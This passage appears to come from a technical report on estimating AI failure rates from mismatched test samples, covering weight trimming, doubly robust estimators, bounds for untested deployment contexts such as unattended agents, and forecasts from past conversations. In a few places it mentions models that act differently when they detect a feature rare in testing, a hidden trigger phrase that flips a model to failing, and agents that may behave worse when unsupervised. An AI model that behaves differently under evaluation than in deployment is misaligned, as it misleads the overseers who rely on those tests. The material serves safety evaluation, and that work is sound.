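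Which case applies depends on how the evaluator chose the tests. A team that deliberately tests many dangerous prompts gives them small weights, and the large weights fall on ordinary requests that seldom fail. Trimming then does little harm but also brings little benefit. Potter and Zheng found this in a simulation with US census data, where trimming reduced the mean squared error for the three quantities that were only weakly related to the weights but could increase it when larger weights went with smaller values. The worked example has the opposite and more dangerous pattern, because its tests underrepresent the contexts where the system fails most.

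### When the weights themselves are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the weights are correct. If a classifier produces some weights that are far too large, trimming them can reduce bias as well as variance.

Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, tested trimming on simulated medical data. For each scenario, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 people with ten background variables. They weighted the untreated people to resemble the treated ones, much as an evaluator weights tests to resemble deployment, and capped the weights at levels from the 99th percentile down to the median. In the most complex scenario, they estimated the weights with a simple logistic regression that left out the interactions and curved relationships in the data.

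Without trimming, the estimated treatment effect was off by 30.3 percent on average. A cap at the 87th percentile reduced this to 6.5 percent and lowered the standard error from 0.102 to 0.080. Trimming beyond the best level substantially increased the bias for every method. The improvement from trimming depended on the weights being poor. When Lee and colleagues estimated the weights with boosted decision trees, which can capture such relationships, trimming did not reduce the bias in any scenario.

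Lee and colleagues conclude that analysts should concentrate on producing better weights and rely less on trimming. In AI tests, it is also useful to distinguish weights that are large by mistake from those that are large but accurate. In the earlier table of classifier errors, a true weight of 99 was estimated as 999, and a cap of 100 would correct that error almost completely. The weight of 30 in the worked example comes from counting requests in two samples and is probably about right. Trimming it would make supervised agents count for less in the estimate without correcting any error.

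### The cap with the least mean squared error

Statisticians usually weigh variance against bias using the *mean squared error*, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The next table applies this measure to the worked example, treating the observed failure rates as the true ones. The last column gives the square root of the mean squared error, which is in the same units as the estimate.

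| Cap | Average estimate | Standard error | Bias | Traffic treated as never failing | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 30.3 | 0 | 0% | 30.3 |
| 20 | 37 | 20.5 | −10 | 5% | 22.8 |
| 15 | 32 | 15.7 | −15 | 7.5% | 21.7 |
| 10 | 27 | 11.0 | −20 | 10% | 22.8 |
| 5 | 22 | 6.7 | −25 | 12.5% | 25.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.9 | −28 | 14% | 28.4 |

A cap of 15 gives the smallest mean squared error. Its average estimate is 32 per 100,000, about a third too low. Caps of 10 and 20 do almost as well, although their average estimates differ from each other by 10 per 100,000. Even a cap of 2, with an average estimate 60 percent below the true rate, has a smaller mean squared error than no trimming.

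A short calculation shows where the 15 comes from. Suppose a single stratum has a weight w above the cap, and the evaluator expects ν failures among its tests. In units of weighted failures, the squared bias is (w − c)²ν² and the variance from that stratum is c²ν. Their sum is smallest at

$$c^{*}=w\,\frac{\nu}{1+\nu}$$

The best cap is half the weight when one failure is expected. With ten expected failures, the cap would rise to about 27 and trim little. With 0.1 expected failures, it would fall to about 3, and the evaluator would discard nine tenths of that stratum's contribution. The criterion therefore trims a neglected context most when the evidence about it is weakest.

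*Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) notes that a cap of zero gives an estimate that is always zero and so has no variance. In the worked example with 19,000 tests, the untrimmed estimate has a relative standard error of 148 percent, so always reporting zero failures would give a smaller mean squared error, even though nobody would accept that as a safety evaluation.

Mean squared error gives this result because it penalizes an estimate that is 20 too low the same as one that is 20 too high. In safety work, the two errors are rarely equally harmful. An overestimate may delay a release or lead to unnecessary tests, while an underestimate may lead to the release of a system that fails more often than anyone agreed to accept. If the evaluator counted squared underestimates ten times as heavily as squared overestimates, the best cap in the worked example would rise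 from 15 to about 24.

One argument for trimming is that an unbiased estimate is of little use if it is usually far from the truth. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the number of failures that happen to occur among the supervised agents, with the other strata at their expected values. The true rate is 47.

| Failures in stratum D | Chance | Untrimmed estimate | Estimate with a cap of 15 |
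|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 37% | 47 | 32 |
| 2 | 18% | 77 | 47 |
| 3 | 6% | 107 | 62 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 137 or more | 77 or more |

The reply is somewhat persuasive. The untrimmed estimate is off by 30 or more in 63 percent of evaluations, compared with 39 percent for the trimmed estimate. A team that had to act on a single number, and for which false alarms were as harmful as missed failures, might well prefer the trimmed estimate.

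But trimming improves only the estimates that were too high. When the tests find no failure in stratum D, there is no heavily weighted failure to trim, and the estimate stays at 17. When they find exactly one, trimming lowers a correct estimate by a third. This doubles the share of evaluations that seriously understate the rate, from 37 to 74 percent. For a safety claim, it would be better to keep the untrimmed estimate and report the Fay–Feuer upper limit beside it, which accounts for the noise without biasing the estimate downward.

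### Letting the results choose the cap

An evaluator does not know the true failure rates, so they have to estimate the mean squared error from the same results. Ionides gives one of several methods for doing this. It estimates the squared bias by squaring the observed loss from trimming and subtracting an estimate of that loss's sampling variance. It then adds the variance of the trimmed estimate and searches for the cap with the smallest total. In Ionides's examples, the chosen cap was close to the best possible one.

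This method does not work when failures are rare. With one failure in stratum D and a cap c between 2 and 30, the observed loss is 30 − c. Its square and its estimated variance are both (30 − c)², so they cancel and the estimated squared bias is zero. That leaves only the variance of the trimmed estimate, which is smallest at the low end of the range, so the method gives a cap of 2 and an estimate of 19. With two failures in D the cap would be 15, and with three it would be 20.

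Bembom and van der Laan estimate the bias with a model of the outcome instead. A calculation of this kind, applied to the plain estimate with each stratum's observed failure rate as the model, gives a cap of 15 when D has one failure and 20 when it has two. If D has no failures, the estimated bias is zero for every cap of 2 or more. Both approaches therefore depend on the observed failures, and the evaluator considered trimming because those failures are scarce.

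The gains are also typically modest. Bembom and van der Laan's method improved efficiency by 1 to 15 percent over cruder trimming rules in most of their simulations. In their study of physical activity and mortality among older people, they estimated a 7 percent gain over untrimmed weights. That was enough to make a non-significant finding statistically significant, so trimming can change a study's conclusion.

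Analysts can also abuse the freedom to choose a threshold. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, warn that thresholds vary widely, remain arbitrary and leave room for cherry-picking. Lee and colleagues likewise call it dangerous that analysts could use trimming to get the result they want. An AI developer has an incentive to lower the cap, because doing so can reduce the plain estimate of the failure rate but never raise it.

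### A limit on the bias

The formula for B(c) lets the evaluator limit the bias without knowing the true failure rates. The share of traffic lost to the cap depends only on the weights. Multiplying it by an upper confidence limit for the failure rate in the trimmed stratum gives an upper limit for the bias:

$$B(c)\;\le\;\sum_s\left(p_s-c\,q_s\right)_+\,u_s$$

Here u is the upper limit for each trimmed stratum. For supervised agents, the limit from the previous section is 1,114 per 100,000 when one of the 500 tests fails. With a cap of 15, the bias is at most 7.5 percent of that, or 84 per 100,000. With no failures in D, the limit is 738 and the bias is at most 55.

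Capping the weights reduces the standard error but adds possible bias, which cancels the apparent gain in precision. The Fay–Feuer interval for the trimmed estimate has an upper limit of 98 per 100,000, compared with 180 for the untrimmed one. But the limit of 98 applies to the trimmed rate, which leaves out half of the supervised agents' traffic. Adding the possible bias of 84 gives 182, slightly worse than not trimming. With no failure in D, the corresponding sum is 69 + 55 = 124, against 122 without trimming.

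With classifier weights, the lost share is the amount by which each test's weight exceeds the cap, averaged over all tests. The evaluator can treat the tests above the cap as one stratum and count the failures in it. The resulting limit is less secure than one for a real stratum, because the AI may fail more often in the group's heaviest contexts than in the rest, and even heavier contexts may be missing from the sample.

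The bound does not cover unattended agents (stratum E), which have no weight to trim. In their tutorial, Liu and colleagues mention newer methods whose trimming bias vanishes as the sample grows, but these work only when the gaps in coverage arose by chance.

### Adding a model of failure

The method of Shi and colleagues mentioned earlier, which combines the weights with a prediction model, gives what statisticians call a *doubly robust* estimate. Write g(x) for the model's predicted probability of failure in context x. The estimate starts with the average prediction over the m contexts in a sample of deployment traffic and uses the n tests to correct it:

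$$\hat R_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w_i\left(y_i-g(x_i)\right)$$

The second sum contains the model's errors on the tests, weighted to represent deployment. If the system fails more often than the model predicts, this correction raises the estimate.

Suppose that the model is fixed before it meets these tests, and that the deployment sample contains only contexts that the tests cover. The deployment average of g then equals the test average of wg, where w is the true weight. Substituting this into the expected value of the estimate and subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

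$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[(\hat w-w)(f-g)\right]$$

This is the product of errors noted earlier. It is zero if either error is zero, hence the name "doubly robust".

Trimming deliberately makes some weights incorrect, and the bias becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[(w-c)_+\,(f-g)\right]$$

This is the earlier trimming bias with f − g in place of f. The model now fills in for the trimmed traffic, so the estimate is right only if the model is right about that traffic. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 10,000 observations and 10,000 repetitions. When the weights were correct but the outcome model was wrong, 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94 percent of the time without trimming. Coverage fell to 71 percent with moderate trimming and to 34 percent with the heaviest.

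Ma and colleagues correct for trimming by fitting a simple polynomial to the observations near the edge of the overlap and using it to reconstruct the contribution of the trimmed ones. This restored coverage to between 94 and 95 percent in that simulation. In one application, to American retirement accounts, the usual estimate was that taking part reduced people's net financial assets by $13,042, because two observations had weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864. For agents that act over many steps, Chen and colleagues report a theoretical result that a doubly robust estimate with a rising cap can converge as fast as it would under good overlap, provided that the average squared weight is finite.

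In the worked example, however, the model doesn't change the estimate. The natural choice is a model that predicts each stratum's observed failure rate. Its errors add up to zero within every stratum, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is the same as the weighted one, 47 per 100,000.

To improve on this, the model has to use failures in the other strata to predict those of supervised agents, but the data provide almost no information about how the two are related. The observed failure rate in D is about ten times the rate in the other three strata combined. Because that ratio is based on one failure in D and 19 in the others, its exact 95 percent interval runs from about a quarter to 66.

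With a cap of 15, the model supplies the failure rate for 7.5 percent of traffic. If it predicts the overall rate of 20 per 100,000 everywhere, the trimmed estimate rises only from 32 to 33.5. If it predicts 200 for supervised agents, the estimate returns to 47, but that prediction depends on the same single failure whose influence the evaluator wanted to reduce. Fitting Ma and colleagues' polynomial would run into the same shortage of data, and it would be harder still because no test in the table has a weight between 2 and 30.

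A failure model can still help if the evaluator trains it on more plentiful data, such as failures from separate stress tests or graded scores for near misses. As long as the weights are correct and untrimmed, a poor model adds noise but no bias. A good model reduces the variance because the large weights then multiply only the failures it did not predict.

### Fixing and reporting a cap

Not trimming is the sensible default when the weights come from a table of strata with counted shares. A cap is easier to defend when a classifier produced the weights and some of the largest are probably errors, but the evaluator should first check the classifier's calibration and fix it if possible.

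An evaluator who trims should choose the cap before seeing which tests failed, and record the choice. The share of traffic lost to trimming is a good basis for choosing the cap because it depends only on the weights. If the evaluator accepts a loss of at most 1 percent of traffic, the lowest permissible cap in the worked example is 28, which would reduce the estimate by only 2 per 100,000. A cap of 10 would mean counting 10 percent of all traffic as perfectly safe.

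The results should include estimates at several caps and the untrimmed estimate. If these agree, the choice of cap made no difference. If they fall steadily as the cap falls, as they do here, much of the estimate comes from a few heavily weighted failures. Because trimming can only lower the plain estimate, the untrimmed figure should appear in the summary, not only in an appendix.

In the worked example, a complete statement for a cap of 15 would give the trimmed estimate of 32 failures per 100,000, along with the estimates for a cap of 10 (27), a cap of 20 (37) and no trimming (47). It would also include two caveats. The cap of 15 treats 7.5 percent of traffic as never failing, which could hide up to 84 more failures per 100,000, and none of these figures includes unattended agents.

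## Deployment contexts that the evaluation never sampled

Unattended agents (stratum E) account for 6 percent of deployment traffic in the worked example and for none of the tests. If r is their failure rate per 100,000, the failure rate of the whole deployment is

$$R = 47 + 0.06\,r$$

The 47 comes from the tests of strata A to D. Those tests contain no information about r, so an evaluator has to either assume a limit on r or make a claim that does not depend on it.

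### Two worlds with the same test results

Two deployments could have the same traffic shares and the same failure rates in strata A to D, but differ in how often unattended agents fail. If those agents never fail, the deployment failure rate is 47 per 100,000. If they always fail, it is 47 + 6,000 = 6,047 per 100,000. The test procedure never produces an unattended agent, so any given set of 100,000 results is equally likely in both cases. A statistical method that uses only the results and the traffic shares therefore gives any particular estimate with the same probability in both cases. An estimate near 47 is about 6,000 too low in the second case, and any estimate is off by at least 3,000 in at least one of the two.

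Statisticians say that such a quantity is *not identified*. Confidence intervals cannot solve this problem. A method with valid 95 percent intervals must include 47 in at least 95 percent of evaluations in the first world, and 6,047 in at least 95 percent in the second. Because any given result is equally likely in both worlds, at least 90 percent of the method's intervals must contain both numbers. Any narrow interval for the whole deployment therefore depends on an assumption about unattended agents.

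The argument works equally well without extreme assumptions, such as that unattended agents always fail, which few people would believe. Failure rates of 50 and 2,000 per 100,000 for these agents would give overall rates of 50 and 167 per 100,000, respectively.

The problem also arises when a context has a small but nonzero probability of appearing in the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave differently when they detect a feature that is rare in testing and common in deployment. If the tests happen to miss the feature, the results are the same however the feature affects the model's behavior.

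### Gaps by chance and gaps by design

A stratum can be empty by chance or because the test procedure cannot produce contexts that belong to it. The second kind of gap is called *structural*. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for medical trials, where eligibility rules often create structural gaps.

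Running more tests of the same kind fills a gap only if the context was missing by chance, and at first the overlap will be thin. Suppose the software that generates the tests switches off human approval in one run out of 50,000, and the first 100,000 tests happen to include none of these runs. Ten million tests would contain about 200 such runs, each with a weight of 3,000.

Structural gaps are common for agents. Chen and colleagues note that deployed agents encounter prompts and tool states that are not in the logs, and that users and environments change after the logs end. A developer who adds a tool after the evaluation creates such a gap on the day of release.

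Statistical models are also much less trustworthy in a structural gap, because they have to be right where the test procedure can never produce data. In a chance gap, later data can expose a model's errors. Zivich and colleagues showed the danger by simulating trials of an HIV treatment that excluded everyone whose count of a type of immune cell was above 300. They tested two scenarios, and a straight line was the correct model for the trial data in both. When the benefit kept rising along that line beyond the cutoff, 95 percent intervals from the extrapolated line contained the true average effect 95 percent of the time. When the true line bent beyond the cutoff, the intervals contained the true average effect only 7 percent of the time.

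### What a single figure assumes

Quoting the self-normalised estimate of 50 per 100,000 for the whole deployment sets r to 50, the average for the covered traffic. That is only a quarter of the estimated rate of 200 for supervised agents. Quoting the plain estimate of 47 for all traffic is even more optimistic, because it sets r to zero. Merging strata D and E sets r to 200, which gives the figure of 59.

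An evaluator can avoid choosing a value by restricting the claim: "The estimated failure rate is 50 per 100,000 in the 94 percent of traffic that does not come from unattended agents." This claim needs no assumption about stratum E, but it does not estimate the failure rate across all traffic. Zivich and colleagues object that restricting a medical result in this way leaves doctors without guidance on the excluded patients, even though doctors must still decide whether to treat them. An AI developer likewise still has to decide whether to let agents run unattended.

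The restricted claim is most useful when the developer decides to switch off unattended mode, but doing so also changes the traffic. If all the unattended-mode users moved to supervised agents, the failure rate would be 59 per 100,000, the same as when the evaluator merged the two strata. The figure is easier to defend here than in the merged case because a person now approves the actions, but it is only right if these users' tasks are no riskier than the ones supervised agents already handle.

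### Worst-case bounds and ceilings

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to report the range of values that remain possible when some outcomes are unobservable. This approach is called *partial identification*. Its simplest version assumes only that the missing failure rate lies between 0 and 100 percent. If μ is the failure rate in the covered traffic and p_E is the share of traffic without tests, both written as proportions, then

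$$(1-p_E)\,\mu \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-p_E)\,\mu + p_E$$

In the worked example, the bounds are 47 and 6,047 per 100,000. They can't be narrowed without a further assumption, because the two imagined worlds reach them exactly.

The distance between the bounds always equals the untested share, here 6 percentage points. A gap this wide would be acceptable for a common outcome. If a chatbot refused 40 percent of requests in the covered traffic, the overall refusal rate would be between 37.6 and 43.6 percent. When failures are rare, the same 6 points make the upper bound more than a hundred times the lower one. To reduce the distance to 10 per 100,000, an evaluator would have to cover 99.99 percent of traffic.

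The bounds are even wider for long agent runs. If 1 percent of an agent's steps lead to situations missing from the tests, and these steps occur independently, about 39 percent of 50-step runs will include at least one. The worst-case upper bound on the share of failing runs is then at least that high. Chen and colleagues list tighter bounds for whole runs as an open problem, and warn that multiplying single-step bounds does not produce them. They also argue that a range is the correct answer when the tests miss some deployment situations, and that it is a mistake to report a bound as if it were an estimate.

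A stated ceiling on r narrows the range. If unattended agents fail at most k times as often as supervised ones, the upper bound is

$$47 + 0.06 \times 200\,k = 47 + 12k$$

With k = 10, the range is 47 to 167 per 100,000. An evaluator who is also confident that removing human approval does not make agents safer can set r to at least 200, which raises the lower bound to 59. Neither assumption comes from the tests, but both are stated explicitly, so a reader who considers a factor of ten too low can set k to 50 and get an upper bound of 647.

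### Limits on how fast failure rates change

A ceiling treats all the missing contexts alike, though some may closely resemble contexts that the evaluator tested. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) use such similarities to obtain tighter bounds in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They study how to predict the results of a new decision rule, such as one that chooses which article to show a visitor, from records collected under an old rule that never took some of the actions the new one would take.

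They assume that the average outcome changes gradually. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between two contexts. A failure rate f is *Lipschitz* with constant L if

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

for every pair of contexts. A small L means that similar contexts have similar failure rates, and an infinite L brings back the worst-case bounds.

The upper bound comes from a *linear program*, which finds the largest value of a sum under linear constraints. Adapted to AI tests, it gives each sampled deployment context i an unknown failure rate t_i. Write m for the number of contexts in the deployment sample. The program is

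$$\text{maximise}\quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{uncovered}} t_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad |t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(x_i,x_j),\qquad 0\le t_i\le 1$$

For every covered context, t_i must also equal the failure rate predicted by a model fitted to the tests. The evaluator adds the resulting maximum to the contribution of the covered traffic. Minimising the same sum gives the lower bound.

With thousands of contexts there are millions of pairs, but Khan and colleagues prove that the program has a simple solution. The highest possible rate for an uncovered context i is

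$$t_i^{\max}=\min\left\{1,\ \min_{j\ \text{covered}}\left[\hat f(x_j)+L\,d(x_i,x_j)\right]\right\}$$

Each covered context limits how high the rate can be at a given distance from it, and the tightest of these limits applies. Uncovered contexts don't tighten each other's limits. If context 1 is covered and contexts 2 and 3 are not, the distance from 1 to 3 through 2 is never shorter than the direct distance, so going through 2 can't give a tighter limit on 3.

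The five strata of the worked example can be placed one step apart on a line, from A to E. The first four have observed failure rates of 17, 20, 32 and 200 per 100,000, and E has no observed rate. The largest change between neighbours is 168, from long documents to supervised agents, so L must be at least 168 per step. If L is 168, the failure rate for unattended agents (E) is between 32 and 368 per 100,000, and the overall rate is between 49 and 69.

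This remarkably narrow range depends almost entirely on the decision to put E one step from D. If the loss of human approval counted as five steps, the upper end would be 110. The choice of L is no better supported. Khan and colleagues point out that the observed data can show that L is too small but never that it is large enough, because outcomes may change much faster in the untested region.

#### What the experiments found

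Khan and colleagues first tested the bounds on 1,299 yeast proteins, each with eight measurements and one of four class labels. A decision rule guessed the class and scored 1 if it was right. The researchers created gaps by removing every guess that had a probability below 5 percent under the old rule. They repeated the experiment 10,000 times and counted how often the bounds came within 0.01 of containing the true success rate.

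| Limit L | 1,000 observations | 5,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| None (worst case) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

For L of 1 or 2, more data made the results worse because the fitted model increasingly broke the limit within the covered region. In effect, the data contradicted the assumption. The program then had no solution, which the researchers counted as a miss. At L = 5, the bounds did nearly as well as the worst-case ones, but the assumption is weak because two proteins that differ by 0.2 on a single measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1, place no limit on each other. The worst-case bounds also missed a quarter of the time with 1,000 observations, even though their assumption always holds, because they don't allow for sampling error in the covered region.

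The other experiment used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. The researchers simulated a more selective rule that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, and then estimated what less selective rules would achieve. Gaps affected between 4.3 and 16.8 percent of the data points. With L = 1, the bounds were 74 to 92 percent narrower than the worst-case ones. Simple extrapolation with a model overestimated the click rates, and the bounds were wider where its error was larger.

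#### Which distance between prompts

These limits are far too loose for rare failures. With L = 1, even if a tested context never fails, an untested context at a distance of only 0.01 could still have a failure rate of 1 percent, or 1,000 per 100,000, which is five times the estimated rate for supervised agents. The limits would be useful here only if L were hundreds of times smaller than in the experiments or the distances were tiny.

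It is also hard to find a measure of distance between prompts under which failure rates change gradually. Embedding distance, the usual choice, may be small between prompts with very different consequences, such as "delete the temporary files" and "delete all the files". A model with a hidden trigger phrase can go from never failing to always failing when someone adds those few words. L would then have to be so large that the bounds would be close to the worst case.

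High-dimensional data make this harder. Khan and colleagues warn that most points in such data are far apart, which loosens the bounds. They also prove that, with d variables, the mean squared error of the estimated bounds can shrink no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). At that rate, halving the error with eight variables takes about 32 times as much data.

A more defensible distance would use features that plausibly drive failures, such as which tools the agent has and whether a person approves its actions. But these are yes-or-no features, and the researchers caution that outcomes may differ sharply between categories. Strata D and E differ in one such feature, and limiting how much it can change the failure rate is equivalent to setting a ceiling on the rate. A smoothness assumption helps more with graded features. If the tests include agent runs of up to 40 steps and deployment includes some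 of 45, it may be reasonable to assume that the failure rate does not jump at step 41.

### The size of the gap and how different it is

Most of these assumptions concern r alone, but the damage from a gap also depends on its size. Huang separates the two in a formula for experiments on people. For failure rates, it becomes

$$R-\mu = p_E\,(r-\mu)$$

If the covered rate is quoted for everyone, it is off by the omitted share multiplied by the difference between the omitted and covered groups' failure rates. If the covered rate is 50 per 100,000 and the omitted 6% are unattended agents that fail at 2,000 per 100,000, the error is 0.06 × (2,000 − 50) = 117 per 100,000, and the overall rate is 167 per 100,000.

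Researchers may find it hard to guess the difference directly, so Huang also expresses the size of the bias in terms of a share of variation:

$$|\text{bias}|=\sqrt{R^2_V\;\sigma^2\;\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Here p is the omitted share, σ² is the variance of the treatment effect across the target population, and R²_V is the share of that variance explained by membership in the omitted group. A summary measure, the *overlap robustness value*, is the smallest value at which p and R²_V, set equal to each other, would cancel the estimated effect.

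The Ugandan cash-grant programme increased vocational training by 337 hours among participants and by an estimated 207 hours after reweighting to the wider population, with a robustness value of 0.37. Reweighting reduced the effect on earnings from 14,000 to 7,220 Ugandan shillings, with a lower robustness value of 0.18.

These values are less reassuring than they look, because participants were between 14 and 59 years old and about 54 percent of the target population was outside that range. Huang's formula implies that, with this share omitted, the omitted group would have to explain only about 23 percent of the variation to cancel the effect on training, and about 4 percent to cancel the effect on earnings.

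Huang also estimates the bias from omitting a group similar to one the researchers observed. Omitting one like the under-18s would bias the training estimate by 193 hours, nearly the whole effect, and the earnings estimate by about five times its own size.

An AI evaluator can make the same comparison by treating a tested stratum as if it were missing. Without supervised agents, the tests cover 79 percent of traffic, and the failure rate there is about 21.5 per 100,000. The observed rate for supervised agents is 200, so assuming they were like the rest would have underestimated their rate by a factor of about nine. If unattended agents differ from all the tested traffic by the same factor, r is about 465 and the overall rate is 75. The factor of nine rests on a single failure, so these estimates are a rough guide to what is plausible and should not serve as an upper bound.

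The share of explained variation, however, is a poor way to judge rare failures. Suppose again that unattended agents fail at 2,000 per 100,000, which more than triples the overall failure rate. Knowing whether an agent ran unattended would explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in whether a request fails, because nearly all requests succeed either way. An evaluator who asked whether stratum E could explain "more than a few percent of the variation" would probably dismiss a serious problem. The ratio of the failure rates is easier to interpret.

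### Dividing the population into three groups

Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, treat absent support and thin overlap together. They divide the target population into an unrepresented group, which the study could not include, an underrepresented group with extreme weights, and a well-represented group. They estimate the effect only in the well-represented group and assume that the effects in the unrepresented and underrepresented groups are k₁ and k₂ times as large. If the groups' shares are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the effect in the well-represented group is τ₃, the overall effect is

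$$\tau = (k_1p_1+k_2p_2+p_3)\,\tau_3$$

They apply this to a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, with 166,270 American treatment admissions as the target. Pregnant women and people under 18, whom the trial excluded, make up 2 percent of the target. Another 8 percent are underrepresented in the trial. In the remaining 90 percent, methadone raised the share of patients who completed treatment by 24.9 percentage points compared with buprenorphine. Even with both multipliers at −4, the overall effect still favors methadone by about 12 points.

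A multiplier of −4 would mean that methadone lowered completion by almost 100 points in the two smaller groups, which is practically the worst case. The conclusion is safe because the effect is large compared with the 10 percent of people whose results are in doubt. Rare failures reverse these proportions. In the worked example, strata A to C are well represented, with a rate of 21.5 per 100,000, and the failure rate is

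$$17 + 3.2\,k_2 + 1.3\,k_1$$

The tests suggest a k₂ of about 9 for supervised agents, and k₁ could in principle be as high as 4,600. The division is still a good way to organise a report, because it separates the figures that more tests of the same kind would improve from those they would not.

### Filling the gap with outside knowledge

A multiplier is easier to defend when it comes from evidence. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) proposed estimating the part covered by the data statistically and filling the gap with a model built from outside information. A 2024 paper by Zivich, Edwards and colleagues extends the method to gaps along a continuous scale and applies it to a trial comparing two HIV drugs with one.

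The trial included 276 women, and the target was a cohort of 1,932 women with HIV. The trial selected participants by immune cell count, and 20 percent of the cohort had counts below the trial's range and 9 percent had counts above it. Among the other 71 percent, the two-drug treatment raised the count after 20 weeks by an estimated 78 cells per cubic millimetre. From earlier drug studies, the researchers judged that the effect would lie between −20 and 150 for women below the range and between −20 and 100 for women above it. The lower bound for the whole cohort is therefore 0.71 × 78 − 0.29 × 20, or about 50. The upper bound is 0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100, or about 94.

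Extrapolating a statistical model gave 51, with a confidence interval from −47 to 150. Zivich and colleagues point out that extrapolation is a special case of their method, in which the analyst is certain that the fitted curve continues unchanged through the gap. Anyone who considers the outside evidence too weak to set bounds should therefore not trust the extrapolation either. The accuracy of their own method depends on the outside information, and in their simulations it performed well when that information was correct on average.

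Approval records may be the most relevant outside knowledge about unattended agents. Suppose a failure counts only if the agent carries out the harmful action, and records of supervised sessions show that people stop 50 to 90 percent of such actions. Without approval, failures would be two to ten times as common, so r would be 400 to 2,000 per 100,000 and the overall rate would be 71 to 167. This is a reason to set the ceiling at ten. The estimate still assumes that users give unattended agents similar tasks and that the agents do not behave worse when unsupervised. Direct tests of unattended agents would be better evidence.

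### How often the untested part may fail

An evaluator can also turn the question around. Suppose the developer will accept at most 100 failures per 100,000 overall. The highest failure rate for unattended agents that meets this limit is

$$r^{*}=\frac{100-47}{0.06}\approx 883$$

This *break-even* rate is 4.4 times the estimated rate for supervised agents and about 18 times the covered average. The evaluator only has to judge whether r could exceed 883, without defending an exact value. For example, if reviewers stop more than about 77 percent of harmful actions, the approval argument puts r above the break-even rate.

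Khan and colleagues recommend using their smoothness limit, L, in the same way, and advise against committing to one value in advance. In the Yahoo data, a rule required to achieve a click rate of at least 4.5 percent would qualify if L was at most 0.5, and the analyst could then ask whether that limit was plausible.

The break-even rate falls quickly as the untested share grows. If unattended agents doubled to 12 percent of traffic and the other strata shrank in proportion, the covered part would contribute 44 failures per 100,000 and the break-even rate would be 467. At 20 percent of traffic it would be 300, which is 1.5 times the supervised rate. A system that met the limit at release could exceed it later just because more people stopped approving each action.

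### Adding sampling error

All of these figures treat the 47 as exact, although its Fay–Feuer interval runs from 7 to 180. Zivich and colleagues distinguish the range that results from not knowing the effect in the gap from the sampling error at each end of that range. In the HIV example, sampling error widens the range from 50–94 to 23–120.

The same approach applies to the worked example when the ceiling on r is a fixed number. The lower limit is 7, and the upper limit is 180 plus the largest contribution that the assumption allows from unattended agents.

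| Assumption about unattended agents | Failure rate, per 100,000 | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| None, for 94% of traffic | 50 | 8 to 192 |
| None, for all traffic | 47 to 6,047 | 7 to 6,180 |
| They fail at no more than 2,000 per 100,000 | 47 to 167 | 7 to 300 |
| They fail at no more than ten times the supervised rate | 47 to 167 | 7 to about 850 |

The last two assumptions differ only when the evaluator includes sampling error. A ceiling of ten times the supervised rate depends on the 500 tests in stratum D, so an error in the supervised rate affects both strata. Each failure in D then represents 30 weighted failures among supervised agents and up to 120 among unattended ones, for a maximum weight of 150. With that weight for stratum D, the Fay–Feuer formula gives the upper limit of about 850.

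If the tests had found no failures in D, ten times the observed rate would be zero, and the calculation that ignores sampling error would put the overall rate at exactly 17. When the calculation includes sampling error, the upper limit is about 560. An evaluator who sets a relative ceiling should therefore never multiply the observed rate alone.

The untested share has sampling error too. If the 6 percent comes from 1,000 labelled deployment contexts, its standard error is about 0.75 percentage points. An error of that size shifts the worst-case upper bound by 750 per 100,000. If the failure rate in untested contexts is capped at 2,000 per 100,000, the same error shifts the upper bound by only 15 per 100,000.

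For large samples, Khan and colleagues recommend Imbens and Manski's 2004 method for putting confidence limits around worst-case bounds. The method relies on normal approximations, which are unreliable when a heavily weighted stratum contains just one failure. The smoothness bounds have no standard confidence interval, because their estimates converge too slowly for the usual theory to apply.

Sampling error also changes the break-even rate. The upper bound for the covered traffic is 180, which exceeds the developer's limit of 100, so these tests cannot establish that the deployment meets the limit, even if unattended agents never fail. For a limit of 300, the break-even rate is (300 − 180)/0.06 = 2,000 per 100,000, less than half of the 4,217 obtained by treating the estimate of 47 as exact.

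## How well mismatched samples have predicted real AI failure rates

OpenAI can directly measure the forecast error from a mismatched sample, because it can compare a forecast based on old conversations with the failure rate it later finds in real traffic. Two studies from June 2026 do this. Williams and colleagues used recent ChatGPT conversations, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), by Sheahan and Carroll, used public chats two to three years old. Both studies drew conversations at random and counted each one equally, without importance weights, so they provide evidence about mismatch and missing contexts but don't test reweighting. Few studies have tested weighting directly, and most of those measured something other than rare failures.

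### Forecasts from the previous model's conversations

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in a sample of conversations between people and the preceding model, GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply, using written instructions for each behaviour. After the release, it used the same instructions to grade replies from GPT-5.4's real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models.

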